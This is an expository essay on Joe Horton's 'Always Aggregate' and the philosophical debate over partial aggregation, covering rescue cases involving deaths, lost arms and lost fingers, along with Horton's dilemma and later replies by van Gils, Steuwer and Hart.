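# Joe Horton's "Always Aggregate" and the case against partial aggregation

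## Partial aggregation and its difficulties before 2018

Partial aggregation is a family of views in moral philosophy about whom to help when a rescuer cannot help everyone. It grew out of two judgments that many people share. The first is that a rescuer should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. The second is that a rescuer should save enough people from paralysis rather than save one person from death. In "Always Aggregate", published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2018, Joe Horton argues that no acceptable view can imply both judgments. Patrick Tomlin had raised an objection to the leading partial views in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), and Horton extends it to every partial view.

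In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2017), Alex Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which most respondents made this pair of judgments. The 532 respondents were mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. Of these, 63.9% would let enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, outweigh a death. Another 31.2% would save the one life in both cases, and only 4.1% would let enough of the lesser harms outweigh the death in both. Voorhoeve admits that the sample is probably skewed towards people interested in the puzzle.

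### Claims and how to count them

In this literature, a claim is a person's moral call on being helped, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Full aggregation is the view that enough weaker claims, however weak, can outweigh any claim. Most consequentialists accept it, according to Kelleher's *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (2014). Non-consequentialists can accept it too. As Tomlin points out, someone can think that enough headaches outweigh a death in a rescue and still think it wrong to kill a person to cure the headaches.

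Non-aggregation is the opposite view, that the claims of different people never add up to outweigh a stronger claim. Partial aggregation, often called limited aggregation, is the intermediate view that weaker claims can add up to outweigh a stronger one in some cases but not others.

A partial aggregator must therefore explain when weaker claims can be added together against a stronger one and when they cannot. The usual answer uses the term "relevant", from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A claim is relevant to a competing claim if it is close enough in strength to be weighed against it. For example, paralysis is close enough to death in seriousness to be relevant to it, but a headache is not.

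F. M. Kamm had already defended a similar idea, the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Cohen's *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution* (2012) retells the case behind it. Two people are mortally ill and there is serum for only one. The first needs slightly less of it, so saving that person would leave enough to cure a bystander's sore throat. Kamm thinks that letting the sore throat decide who lives would be unjust, and that the two should have equal chances in a lottery. If one sore throat cannot decide an otherwise even choice, neither can a million. The answer would be different if the spare serum could save the bystander's leg.

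One sore throat might fail to tip the choice merely because its weight is small, so the step from one sore throat to a million needs support. Bourguignon and Mossé argue in *How to Count Sore Throats* (2025) that letting the sore throat decide would deprive one of the dying people of a fair 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats could outweigh. They also point out that breaking a tie differs from outweighing. Kamm holds that paralysis in one leg can break a tie between two deaths, although no number of such paralyses outweighs a single death. So the serum case alone cannot show which claims count when the claims of many compete directly with the claim of one.

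Kamm later argued in *Bioethical Prescriptions* (2014) that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that would save another person's life, and that as long as each person has this duty, no number of sore throats can together outweigh the life. *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* (Voorhoeve 2015) quotes this argument.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

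Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
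4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The rescuer should pick the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

The fourth part needs the most philosophical argument, because it requires a standard for "strong enough". Voorhoeve's standard is a test of permissible selfishness. A weaker claim is strong enough if the person who has it could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim while caring about their own welfare as much as morality allows and about the stranger's as little as morality allows. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine on themselves rather than save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant to death, because someone about to get one may not use the medicine on themselves instead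 of saving the stranger.

Voorhoeve argues that a test about what people may do for themselves should also govern a third party with no stake in the matter, because it tracks a kind of unanimity. When the weaker claims are headaches, each sufferer, compared one at a time with the dying person, would have to agree that saving the life comes first. A rescuer who saved the life would be respecting a verdict that holds from everyone's point of view. When the weaker claims are paraplegias, there is no such agreement, and the rescuer may settle the conflict by adding up the claims.

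John Halstead objected in 2016 that this assumes the intuitions it is supposed to justify. Voorhoeve replies that the case judgments and the principle are meant to support each other, which is how moral theories are generally justified. That seems fair, but it makes the view only as secure as its verdicts in further cases.

Kamm does not accept all of those verdicts and denies in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) that even 10,000 paraplegias could outweigh one death, a position Voorhoeve calls absurd. Partial aggregators also disagree about what makes a small claim irrelevant. Hart (2024) describes some of their accounts in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Kamm holds that giving a lost finger any weight would show disrespect to the dying person, while Victor Tadros holds that the claim against death defeats any duty the lost finger would otherwise ground. The difficulties below arise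 whichever of these accounts is right.

Another worry is practical. John Broome has pointed out that Britain's National Health Service provides millions of headache pills from a fixed budget, which presumably means that someone's life goes unsaved. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes become serious, and that taxpayers may put more money into a system that treats their minor ailments, in which case the pills don't divert money from saving lives. In Oregon's 1990 plan for its Medicaid programme, where treating minor ailments did compete with saving lives, officials ranked tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

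### Arms, fingers and a cycle

The arguments over Horton's paper use three harms: death, the loss of an arm and the loss of a finger. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils 2019) sets out Horton's stipulations that twenty lost arms outweigh one death and 4,000 lost fingers outweigh twenty lost arms, but no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. In terms of relevance, a lost finger is relevant to a lost arm, and a lost arm to a death, but a lost finger is not relevant to a death. Readers who doubt that anyone must give up a finger for a stranger's life can substitute a smaller injury, since the arguments need only three harms related in this way.

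Put the verdicts side by side and they form a cycle:

- twenty arms over one death
- 4,000 fingers over twenty arms
- one death over 4,000 fingers

Partial aggregation seems to require an intransitive "ought". If "ought to be saved over" were transitive, as "is taller than" is, the top two verdicts would entail that the rescuer ought to save 4,000 fingers over one death, which the partial aggregator denies.

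Tomlin does not find this very troubling, and argues that even utilitarians should expect it. Suppose a utilitarian must give some good to Ann, Ben or Cara. Everyone else would be happiest if Ann got it, next happiest if Ben did, and least happy if Cara did. But Cara would be so miserable if she lost to Ann, though not if she lost to Ben, that her misery would outweigh the others' preference for Ann over Cara. In pairwise contests the utilitarian should then choose Ann over Ben, Ben over Cara, and Cara over Ann.

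The utilitarian can restore a consistent ordering by saying that choosing Ann and thereby crushing Cara is a different option from choosing Ann when only Ben stands to lose. But then the partial aggregator can say that saving fingers while someone dies is a different option from saving fingers while people lose arms. This reply is harder to defend for Larry Temkin, who applies relevance to which outcomes are better and not only to whom one ought to save, because it is much harder to believe that "better, all things considered" is cyclic.

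A related objection involves a choice among all three groups. Since a death is at stake, the fingers are irrelevant, and Aggregate Relevant Claims implies that the rescuer should save the arms. If the rescuer cannot save the dying person, however, it implies that the rescuer should save the fingers instead. So the choice between arms and fingers depends on whether the rescuer could save someone they will not save in either case.

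Voorhoeve thinks ordinary morality works the same way. You may refuse an asylum seeker your spare room, because offering it would go beyond your duty. Then an old friend, whom you once promised a long stay, asks for the room. It would now be wrong to keep the room empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of your friend. The friend's request changes what you may do even if the friend never gets the room.

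The analogy is good, but it does not save Voorhoeve's own rationale. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, observes that people with very weak claims might be expected to stand aside for a dying person, but if they do so here, the dying person still dies and the help goes to the people with intermediate claims. Van Gils finds no answer to this and would limit the view to choices between two groups.

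### Tomlin's mixed groups

Confining the view in that way does not help against Tomlin, who thinks the standard replies to the cycle succeed and looks for trouble elsewhere. Tomlin's cases involve only two groups, but people within a group face different harms, as patients in any real hospital do. It then becomes unclear which claim a weaker claim must be close to in order to count. Tomlin calls this the anchoring problem, the anchoring claim being the one against which a rescuer measures the others. Voorhoeve's phrase "the strongest competing claim" allows two readings:

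- **Anchor by Strength:** a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on either side.
- **Anchor by Competition:** a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the opposing side.

When everyone in a group faces the same harm, the readings give the same result. The table illustrates Tomlin's point with arms and fingers, but Tomlin's original cases use death, "severe impairment" and "mild impairment", with different numbers.

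| Case | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat, at first | 4,000 fingers | 20 arms |
| Lifeboat, after the addition | 4,000 fingers and 1 death | 20 arms |
| Billion fingers, at first | 1 death | 20 arms |
| Billion fingers, after the additions | 1 death and 4,000 fingers | 20 arms and 1 billion fingers |

Anchor by Strength fails in the lifeboat case. A crew is correctly heading for group A, since 4,000 fingers outweigh twenty arms. The crew then learns that group A also includes a dying person. The strongest claim in either group is now a claim against death, and the fingers no longer count because they are not relevant to it. Twenty arms outweigh one death, so the view implies that the crew should turn around because group A has one more person to save.

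This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that merely adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth choosing against a fixed alternative. A defender of partial aggregation who has already given up transitivity can still keep this principle, which is much narrower. The defender also cannot appeal to respect for the dying person, because that person is in the boat that the crew has just abandoned.

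Anchor by Competition gives the right answer in the lifeboat case, because the fingers in group A compete with nothing worse than a lost arm. It fails in the case of the billion fingers. At first, group A contains one person facing death and group B contains twenty people who would each lose an arm. The rescuer should save group B, since twenty arms outweigh one death. Then 4,000 people who would each lose a finger join group A, and a billion more join group B. The 4,000 fingers count because they compete with arms, but the billion do not because they compete with a death. The rescuer must therefore weigh a death and 4,000 fingers against twenty arms. Since the fingers alone would outweigh the arms, the rescuer must switch to group A.

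Here the rule violates Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that all claims of equal strength should get equal weight in deciding which group to save. The rule can even count a weaker claim and ignore a stronger one, as would happen if the billion in group B each stood to lose slightly more than a finger. Appealing to respect again does not help, because the rescuer was already prepared, without disrespect, to let one person die for the sake of those same twenty people, and it is hard to see how also saving a billion others could be disrespectful.

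Tomlin tries another rule, on which all claims of a given strength are irrelevant if any of them is. Suppose group A contains twenty people who would each lose an arm and one who would lose a finger, while group B contains 4,001 people who would each lose a finger. The rule favors group B. If a dying person is added to group B, the finger claim in group A becomes irrelevant because it competes with a death, and the rule then makes every other finger claim irrelevant too. Only the twenty arms and the death still count, so adding the dying person makes group B lose.

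Under another rule, if any claim counts, so does every claim at least as strong. When one person's claim to be saved from death competes with a vast number of claims to be saved from a finger injury, the death claim wins. But if a finger claim is added to the dying person's side, it counts because it competes only with other finger claims. All the finger claims then count, and those on the other side together outweigh the death claim. Tomlin fears that no anchoring rule can satisfy both principles. If anchors affect only the claims on the other side, equal claims can get unequal treatment, and if a single anchor applies to all claims, adding a claim can harm its own group.

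### Local Relevance

All of these rules assume that a claim is either relevant to the whole decision or irrelevant to it. Tadros drops this assumption. On the view Tadros calls Local Relevance, a claim may count against some competing claims but not others. Horton examined the view in 2018, a year before Tadros's paper, "Localized Restricted Aggregation", came out. As van Gils explains it, a lost finger can never offset a death, but it can still offset a lost arm or another lost finger. The rescuer decides by balancing claims, which means setting claims on one side against claims of comparable total weight on the other and removing both from consideration.

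In the lifeboat case, the arrival of the dying person no longer causes a problem. The 4,000 fingers are still relevant to the arms opposite them and still outweigh them, and group B has nothing left to set against the death, so the crew keeps its course. In the case of the billion fingers, the rescuer can set the twenty arms against the death, which they outweigh, and the billion fingers against the 4,000, which they far outweigh. Group B therefore wins, which is the right result. Every finger is treated the same way, since each can count against arms and other fingers but not against a death.

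That result, however, depends on the order of balancing, which the definition leaves open and later authors tried to settle with their own rules. Suppose the rescuer first balances the 4,000 fingers in group A against the twenty arms in group B. This cancels the arms, leaving only fingers to weigh against the dying person, so group A wins even though there are a billion people on the other side.

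## Horton's dilemma of 2018, step by step

"Always Aggregate" argues that any view that gives the partial aggregator's verdicts about deaths, arms and fingers must go wrong in some cases where people with different claims share a group. The paper therefore holds that no order of balancing will work, and that Tomlin's difficulty does not come from any particular rule for deciding which claims count. Horton's cases keep the same ratios, twenty arms to outweigh a death and 4,000 fingers to outweigh twenty arms.

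### Adding the same claims to both groups

Van Gils sets out four of the cases under Horton's own numbering. Case 6 has two stages.

| Case 6 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 death | 4,000 fingers |
| Stage 2 | 1 death and 20 arms | 4,000 fingers and 20 arms |

At Stage 1, the partial aggregator must save group A. At Stage 2, twenty people who would each lose an arm join each group. Horton holds that if you should save A at Stage 1, it must be at least permissible to save A at Stage 2. His general claim, the equal-additions premise, is that if you should save a group, adding the same number of equally strong claims to both groups cannot make saving it wrong.

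The premise excludes only a complete reversal, in which the group that the rescuer had to save becomes one that the rescuer must abandon. It allows for the view that adding twenty people to each side makes the original difference matter less, so that the rescuer may now toss a coin.

Tomlin had already used a two-stage case of this kind, in which one dying person is weighed against ten people facing severe impairment, and then ten people facing mild impairment are added to each side. Tomlin expects the verdict to stand because the new claims are either relevant and offset each other, or irrelevant and make no difference. A defender of Local Relevance rejects that either-or, but the premise is plausible without it. Suppose a crew heading for boat A hears over the radio that each boat has twenty more people aboard, all with the same injury. It is hard to see why this news would be a reason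 to turn around.

Local Relevance can nonetheless produce that result, because the rescuer can balance the Stage 2 claims in two ways:

- **Arms against arms.** The rescuer sets the twenty arms in A against the twenty arms in B and removes both. One death remains against 4,000 fingers, so A wins, as it did at Stage 1.
- **Arms against fingers.** The rescuer sets the twenty arms in A against 2,000 of the fingers in B, taking these to be of comparable weight, and removes both. One death remains against twenty arms and 2,000 fingers. The arms outweigh the death, so B wins.

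Balancing arms against fingers is consistent with Local Relevance, because the rescuer never weighs a finger against the death. Yet the fingers determine the outcome, since balancing them against the arms in A leaves the arms in B free to outweigh the death. Without the fingers, the arms on the two sides would offset each other, and nothing would weigh against the death.

According to Steuwer in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Horton's diagnosis is that the additions "activate" the irrelevant claims. At Stage 1 the finger claims compete only with a death, against which they count for nothing. Once people who would lose an arm join the dying person, the finger claims count against the arm claims.

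The reversal also doesn't depend on a perverse choice of order. Steuwer restates the case with one severe impairment in group A, 1,000 mild impairments in group B, and eleven moderate impairments added to each. Ten moderate impairments balance one severe impairment, and ten mild ones balance one moderate one. Suppose the rescuer starts with the strongest claim and works down, which seems as natural as any other order. Ten of the moderate claims in B balance the severe claim in A. The eleventh balances one of the moderate claims in A, leaving ten there. A hundred mild claims would balance those ten, and B has a thousand. So B wins, although the severe claim should have won easily without the added moderate ones.

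Hart shows that the additions need not be equal. In Hart's version, a hospital is about to send its resources to a ward with one dying man rather than to a ward with a thousand patients who would each lose a finger. A hundred patients who would each lose a limb then join the dying man's ward, and five join the other. Hart stipulates that five lost limbs outweigh a death and that a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred lost limbs. A view that balances the five limbs against the death therefore implies that the hospital should redirect its resources to the other ward, even though the dying man's ward gained twenty times as many new patients. Some views would imply the same if the hundred newcomers faced paraplegia, which is worse than losing a limb.

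An obvious remedy is to require the rescuer to balance like with like first, offsetting arms against arms before offsetting them against anything else. Horton grants, for the sake of argument, that a defender of Local Relevance could justify this rule.

### Combining two winners and two losers

The next three cases show why the remedy is not enough.

| Case | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
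| Case 7 | C: 1 death | D: 20 arms |
| Case 8 | E: 20 arms | F: 4,000 fingers |
| Case 9 | C and E: 1 death and 20 arms | D and F: 20 arms and 4,000 fingers |

In Case 7 the rescuer should save D rather than C, and in Case 8 the rescuer should save F rather than E. Both verdicts follow from the stipulations, and no question arises about the order of balancing because each group contains only one kind of claim. In Case 9 the rescuer must save either C and E together or D and F together. The four groups have the same members as before, so one would expect that the rescuer should save D and F.

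Hart calls the principle behind this expectation Weak Additivity. Here it means that if you should save D rather than C, and F rather than E, then you should save D and F rather than C and E.

But C and E together contain one death and twenty arms, like group A at Stage 2 of Case 6, and D and F together contain twenty arms and 4,000 fingers, like group B. Case 9 is therefore the same choice. If the rescuer balances arms against arms, C and E win, although each lost on its own. If the rescuer balances arms against fingers, D and F win. But then group B must also win at Stage 2 of Case 6, so adding the same claims to both groups has reversed the choice.

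Horton argues that it would be inconsistent to balance one way in Case 6 and the other way in Case 9. The cases differ only in how the groups came together. One rescuer might watch two boats fill up, as in Case 6, while another sees four small boats tie up in pairs, as in Case 9. If the people and the injuries are the same, it is hard to believe that the two rescuers have different duties.

So a partial aggregator faces a dilemma. Either adding the same claims to both groups reverses which group the rescuer must save, or, when two separate choices are combined into one, the rescuer may save the two groups that lost separately instead of the two that won.

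Horton puts the dilemma in terms of balancing claims, but it also applies to Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims, which involves no balancing, on either of Tomlin's readings. On Anchor by Strength, the death makes every finger irrelevant, and a death and twenty arms outweigh twenty arms. On Anchor by Competition, the fingers in group B do not count because they compete with a death, while all the other claims count, and the result is the same. Both readings therefore handle Case 6 well, but in Case 9 they favor the two losers over the two winners.

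### The argument as a set of premises

One can state the argument without mentioning balancing. Its first three premises are the verdicts that make the view partially aggregative.

1. You should save one person from death rather than 4,000 people from losing a finger.
2. You should save twenty people from losing an arm rather than one person from death.
3. You should save 4,000 people from losing a finger rather than twenty people from losing an arm.
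4. If you should save one group rather than another, adding the same number of equally strong claims to both cannot make saving it wrong (the equal-additions premise).
5. If you should save one group rather than its rival, and another group rather than its own rival, then you should save the two winners together rather than the two rivals together (Weak Additivity).

If we add twenty arms to each side of premise 1, premise 4 implies that it is permissible to save one life and twenty arms rather than 4,000 fingers and twenty arms. But if we combine the preferred options from premises 2 and 3, premise 5 implies that you should save the fingers and the arms instead, so it is wrong to save the life and the arms. The same act in the same choice is then both permissible and wrong, so at least one of the five premises must be false.

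None of the premises involves relevance, anchoring claims or respect for the dying person. A partial aggregator who keeps the first three verdicts therefore faces the contradiction however they explain why a finger cannot count against a death.

Full aggregation and non-aggregation avoid the contradiction because each gives up at least one of those verdicts.

| Choice | Full aggregation | Non-aggregation | Partial aggregation |
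|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 4,000 fingers | fingers | death | death |
| 1 death or 20 arms | arms | death | arms |
| 20 arms or 4,000 fingers | fingers | arms | fingers |
| 1 death and 20 arms, or 20 arms and 4,000 fingers | arms and fingers | death and arms | premises 4 and 5 conflict |

A full aggregator who accepts these weights denies premise 1, since 4,000 fingers outweigh something that outweighs a death. A non-aggregator denies premises 2 and 3. The last row is not a problem for either view, so Horton can present the result as a problem for partial aggregation alone and conclude in favor of full aggregation.

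The partial aggregator may not be committed to all of the first three premises. The two judgments that motivate the view involve death, paralysis and headaches, and they are compatible with dividing harms into serious and trivial. On that version, enough paralyses outweigh a death, but no number of headaches outweighs a death or a paralysis. There is then no intermediate harm like the lost arm, which is close enough to death for enough lost arms to outweigh a death, and close enough to the finger injury for enough finger injuries to outweigh a lost arm.

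This escape runs into trouble because harms come in very fine degrees. They can be listed from death down to a mild headache, with each harm only slightly less bad than the one before. Let the lesser harm be the first on the list that cannot outweigh a single death in any number. If enough cases of any harm outweigh any given number of cases of the harm just above it, the lesser harm cannot be right below death. There must be an intermediate harm just above it. Enough cases of the intermediate harm outweigh a death, and enough cases of the lesser harm outweigh those cases of the intermediate harm. Death, the intermediate harm and the lesser harm then stand to one another as death, arm and finger do in the first three premises.

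To block this, a partial aggregator must hold that the list contains two neighboring harms, barely different in severity, such that no number of cases of the milder one can outweigh some number of cases of the more severe one. This position is consistent, but it fits poorly with the idea of relevance, on which weaker claims count against a stronger one because they are close to it in strength.

### How the dilemma differs from the old complaint about cycles

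The first three premises form the cycle that critics had long used against partial aggregation. Those critics had to either assume transitivity or consider a choice among three groups at once to derive a contradiction from the cycle.

Every choice in Horton's cases has just two options, so a partial aggregator cannot avoid the dilemma by limiting their view to choices between two groups, or by arguing that the presence of a third group changes the situation.

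Premises 4 and 5 take the place of transitivity in the older complaint, and together they rule out the cycle. Anyone who has already accepted the cycle must therefore reject one of them. So the dilemma can show that accepting the cycle has worse implications than it seemed to, but not that the partial aggregator's view was free of cycles and has now run into trouble. Steuwer reports that Horton thinks the argument makes intransitivity look less innocuous than defenders of partial aggregation had claimed.

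This is because the cycle now affects a single choice between two groups, one of which the rescuer must save. A rescuer in Case 9 can compare the death with the arms in the other group and the remaining arms with the fingers, in which case D and F win both comparisons. Or the rescuer can compare the death with the fingers and the arms with the arms, in which case C and E win one comparison and tie the other. If the three verdicts were transitive, 4,000 fingers would outweigh a death, and both pairings would favor D and F. Because the verdicts form a cycle, the two pairings favor different groups.

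### The buttons and the arm span

A partial aggregator might decide that the second horn is tolerable, and that a rescuer may save C and E in Case 9 even though D and F won separately. Horton answers with an example that Hart quotes. You have two buttons on your left, C and D, and two on your right, E and F. Each button saves the group with the same letter, and you can press only one in each pair. Your arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once.

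You must therefore deal with the pairs one at a time. You face Case 7 on the left and Case 8 on the right, so you should press D on the left and F on the right. Twenty people keep their arms, 4,000 keep their fingers, and one person dies. But if your arms had been slightly longer, you could have pressed a button on each side at once. On the view Horton criticizes, you could then permissibly have pressed C and E together, saving the dying person and the twenty people in E.

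The example is meant to show that dropping Weak Additivity has serious consequences for a partial aggregator. Without it, a person's claim to be saved from death may depend on an inch's difference in the rescuer's reach. In Case 9, a defender can at least say that combining the groups brings new people into competition. With the buttons, nobody changes groups and nobody's injury changes. The only difference is whether the rescuer presses two buttons at once or one after the other. Hart disputes whether the buttons reproduce the choice in Case 9, because pressing D leaves the rescuer free to press E.

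## Replies to the dilemma, 2019 to 2025

Defenders of partial aggregation have mostly answered Horton by accepting one horn of the dilemma and arguing that it is tolerable. Some accept the first, the reversal in Case 6, and others accept the second, the permission to save the two losing groups in Case 9.

### Two ways to fix the order of balancing

Local Relevance lands on neither horn until someone says in what order to balance the claims. Van Gils, working partly with Tomlin, proposed two rules. Sequential Claims-Matching, which Garrett Cullity first suggested, starts with the strongest claims and works down:

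1. Find the strongest kind of claim in either group and offset claims of that kind one for one.
2. If some of them remain on one side, check whether the other side has relevant claims that outweigh them. If it does not, save the side where they remain.
3. If it does, set the remaining claims aside together with enough of the relevant claims to balance them.
4. Repeat with the strongest kind of claim still in play, until at most one group has claims left.

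At Stage 2 of Horton's Case 6, group A contains one death and twenty arms, and group B contains twenty arms and 4,000 fingers. Van Gils assumes that nineteen arms exactly balance a death. Nineteen of the arms in B then balance the death in A, and the twentieth balances one of the arms in A. That leaves nineteen arms in A against 4,000 fingers in B. The fingers outweigh the arms, so the rescuer must save B. Before the arms were added, the rescuer had to save A, so Sequential Claims-Matching faces the first horn of the dilemma.

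In Horton's harsher version of the case, group B starts with an enormous number of fingers at stake. A million people who would each lose an arm then join the dying person in A, and only twenty such people join B. Under Sequential Claims-Matching, the rescuer must still switch to B, because the fingers outweigh the 999,999 arms that remain in A after the matching. Van Gils is tempted to accept this, on the grounds that the newcomers change the moral character of the competition and the rescuer must redo the matching from scratch. But the rule already requires redoing the matching, and a defender still needs to explain why a million extra people on the dying person's side should count against that side.

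The rule also has gaps. Sometimes two kinds of claim are relevant to the claim that needs balancing, and the outcome can depend on which kind the rescuer uses. Claims also don't always balance in whole numbers. Van Gils imagines one person who stands to lose 50 quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines length and quality of life) and three people who would each lose 20. Two and a half of the smaller claims balance the larger one, which leaves half a claim over. If a weaker claim has to be relevant only to the leftover part, and that part is tiny, who lives could depend on a claim as weak as a sore throat.

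The other rule, Strongest Decides, lets the person with the strongest claim choose the order in which claims are balanced. If any permissible way of balancing them leads to saving that person, the rescuer uses it. In Case 6, the dying person would want arms balanced against arms, so the rescuer saves A and the view avoids the first horn of the dilemma. But the rule also requires the rescuer to save C and E in Case 9, which is the second horn.

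### Composition and the football coach

Van Gils argues that the second horn does not undermine partial aggregation, because Horton commits a fallacy of composition by inferring that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Even if D should win against C, and F against E, that would not settle what to do about the combinations. In van Gils's example, a football coach should prefer one striker to a rival and, for another position, an established player to a younger one. But the younger player is the first striker's little brother, who often loses out to him and would be crushed to be left out while his brother plays. So the coach should not choose both the first striker and the established player, though each is the better choice separately.

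This shows that Weak Additivity is not a truth of logic, but Horton can rely on a substantive moral principle without committing a fallacy. The coach's case also differs from Horton's. The younger brother suffers something new when the coach combines the two choices, whereas nobody in Case 9 suffers anything new when four groups become two. If we restrict Weak Additivity to combinations that add no harm, it still covers Case 9 but not the coach's case.

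Van Gils also makes the better point that Horton relies on something close to the transitivity of "ought to be saved over", which partial aggregators already reject. To use this point, they need to explain what changes when the groups combine.

### Steuwer's veto

Steuwer tries to explain it by appealing to respect. On the view he calls Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, the rescuer balances claims from the strongest down, subject to two conditions. Only claims that are relevant to each other can balance each other. And anyone with a strong claim can veto counting claims that are irrelevant to theirs, if counting them would lead the rescuer not to save that person. A rescuer can respectfully tell a dying person that many others would otherwise become paraplegic, but citing a large number of headaches would trivialize the death.

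In Case 6, the dying person vetoes counting the fingers. That leaves a death and twenty arms on one side and twenty arms on the other, so A wins. The veto is limited because a person who would lose even without the weaker claims gains nothing by excluding them. If the arms outweigh the death when the fingers are excluded, the rescuer may then count the fingers on both sides.

Because the view still favors A in Case 6, it also favors C and E in Case 9. Steuwer accepts that it violates Weak Additivity, which he calls agglomeration. He thinks the principle would have force if scaling up a choice reversed the verdict while everyone was affected in the same way as before. But in Horton's cases, combining the groups puts people with different injuries into new relations with one another, which changes what the rescuer can say to those who lose.

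The view doesn't fully escape the first horn, however, as Steuwer's example shows when restated with Horton's harms. Group A contains one death and 4,000 fingers, and group B contains twenty arms. The fingers are relevant to the arms, so A wins. One more dying person then joins each group. The dying person in B can now veto the fingers, which leaves two deaths against one death and twenty arms, so B wins even though the same harm was added to both groups.

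Steuwer defends the reversal by arguing that the rescuer can no longer justify choosing on the basis of the fingers, because doing so would now leave someone in B to die. But the rescuer who switches to B leaves two people to die instead of one. Hart counts Steuwer's reply as a version of the first horn, which seems right. Steuwer's view is incompatible with both the equal-additions premise and Weak Additivity.

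### Pairing the groups differently

A partial aggregator cannot keep Weak Additivity by accepting the first horn. Steuwer showed this by dividing a single case into pairs in two ways, and Hart made this point central to his reply to Horton.

Hart uses four harms, which in order of severity are death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. A claim is relevant to claims up to two steps above it, so a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. Two claims balance one claim a step above them, and four balance one claim two steps above. A hospital with four wards can then face these choices:

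| Pairing | Choice | Ward to help |
|---|---|---|
| One way | 1 death or 5 limbs | 5 limbs |
| One way | 100 paraplegias or 1,000 fingers | 1,000 fingers |
| The other way | 1 death or 1,000 fingers | 1 death |
| The other way | 100 paraplegias or 5 limbs | 100 paraplegias |

Suppose administrators merge the dying patient's ward with the paraplegia ward, and the limb ward with the finger ward. By Weak Additivity, the top two verdicts imply that the hospital should help the limb and finger patients, while the bottom two imply that it should help the dying patient and the paraplegia patients instead. These conclusions contradict each other, so a view that gives all four verdicts must reject Weak Additivity.

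Horton's own numbers do not quite produce this result, because pairing his four groups the other way makes one of the choices a tie between twenty arms and twenty arms. Hart uses unequal numbers, so one side wins that choice.

Hart concludes that Horton's dilemma is not really a dilemma, because a partial aggregator gains nothing by accepting the first horn. Sequential Claims-Matching accepts the first horn in Case 6 but still violates Weak Additivity there, because it favors the limb and finger patients, who lost both choices under the second pairing.

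Hart's argument is sound, but it also helps Horton. It doesn't use the equal-additions premise, so a critic can derive a contradiction from Weak Additivity and verdicts about groups in which everyone faces the same harm. Horton had let partial aggregators choose which principle to reject, but Hart shows that they must reject Weak Additivity. Their position now depends on how bad it is to do so.

### Match by Closeness

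Hart treats Weak Additivity as a default that holds unless the things we combine interact. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a DVD is worth less to someone who already owns the film on Blu-ray. On any partial view, claims also interact, since a death can make a lost finger irrelevant. But interaction doesn't excuse every violation of Weak Additivity, and Hart criticizes Steuwer for appealing to interactions without saying when they matter.

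In the merged wards, the finger patients compete with a dying patient as well as with the paraplegia patients. Their claims can affect the decision only if something else outweighs the death. The five lost limbs could outweigh it, but they now compete with the paraplegias too. The decision therefore depends on whether the hospital matches the limbs with the death or with the paraplegias.

Hart's rule, Match by Closeness, is to match claims with the closest relevant claims where possible. A lost limb is one step from paraplegia and two from death, so the five lost limbs are matched with the paraplegias and balance 2.5 of them. This leaves one death and 97.5 paraplegias against 1,000 lost fingers. The fingers would outweigh the paraplegias, but they cannot count against the death, so the hospital should help the dying patient and the paraplegia patients.

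Hart defends the rule partly by considering what the hospital can say to patients it turns away. He thinks it is better to tell someone facing paraplegia that others will be spared paraplegia than that others will keep their fingers. Kamm already holds that equal and opposing claims should balance each other, and Match by Closeness extends this to claims that are nearly equal. While the wards are separate, the closest comparisons the hospital can make are between lost limbs and a death, and between lost fingers and paraplegias. Merging the wards allows closer comparisons, which is why Hart lets the verdict change.

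The rule does satisfy the equal-additions premise. Equal claims are as close in strength as claims can be, so adding the same claims to both groups makes them offset each other and leaves the original comparison unchanged.

The hospital example may make Hart's rule look better than it is. Many people would rather help one dying patient and a hundred people facing paraplegia than five people losing a limb and a thousand losing a finger, but they might doubt that a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. If so, their agreement with Hart about the merged wards is not evidence for his rule.

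### Dominance

One might ask why equal additions can't turn losers into winners if combining groups can. Hart answers that rejecting a general principle does not require rejecting its more specific applications, so Weak Additivity can fail while the Principle of Net Addition holds. Van Gils and Tomlin formulated the latter principle, under which, when claims of equal strength are added to two groups in different numbers, the group that gains more cannot become less choiceworthy relative to the other.

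Hart appeals to dominance to explain why the specific principle should survive. One set of claims dominates another if it is better in some respect and at least equal in every other. If a million arms join one group and twenty join the other, the million dominate, so switching to favor the group that gained only twenty would ignore an advantage that nothing offsets. We can see Case 9 as Case 7 with twenty arms added to the death and 4,000 fingers added to the other twenty arms. Each added arm is a stronger claim than each added finger, but the added fingers are more numerous, so neither addition dominates.

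Strictly, equal additions don't dominate each other either, so the principle does not cover Case 6 as Horton first states it. Adding twenty-one arms to A and twenty to B easily fixes this. Sequential Claims-Matching still switches to B, provided that 4,000 fingers outweigh the twenty arms left in A.

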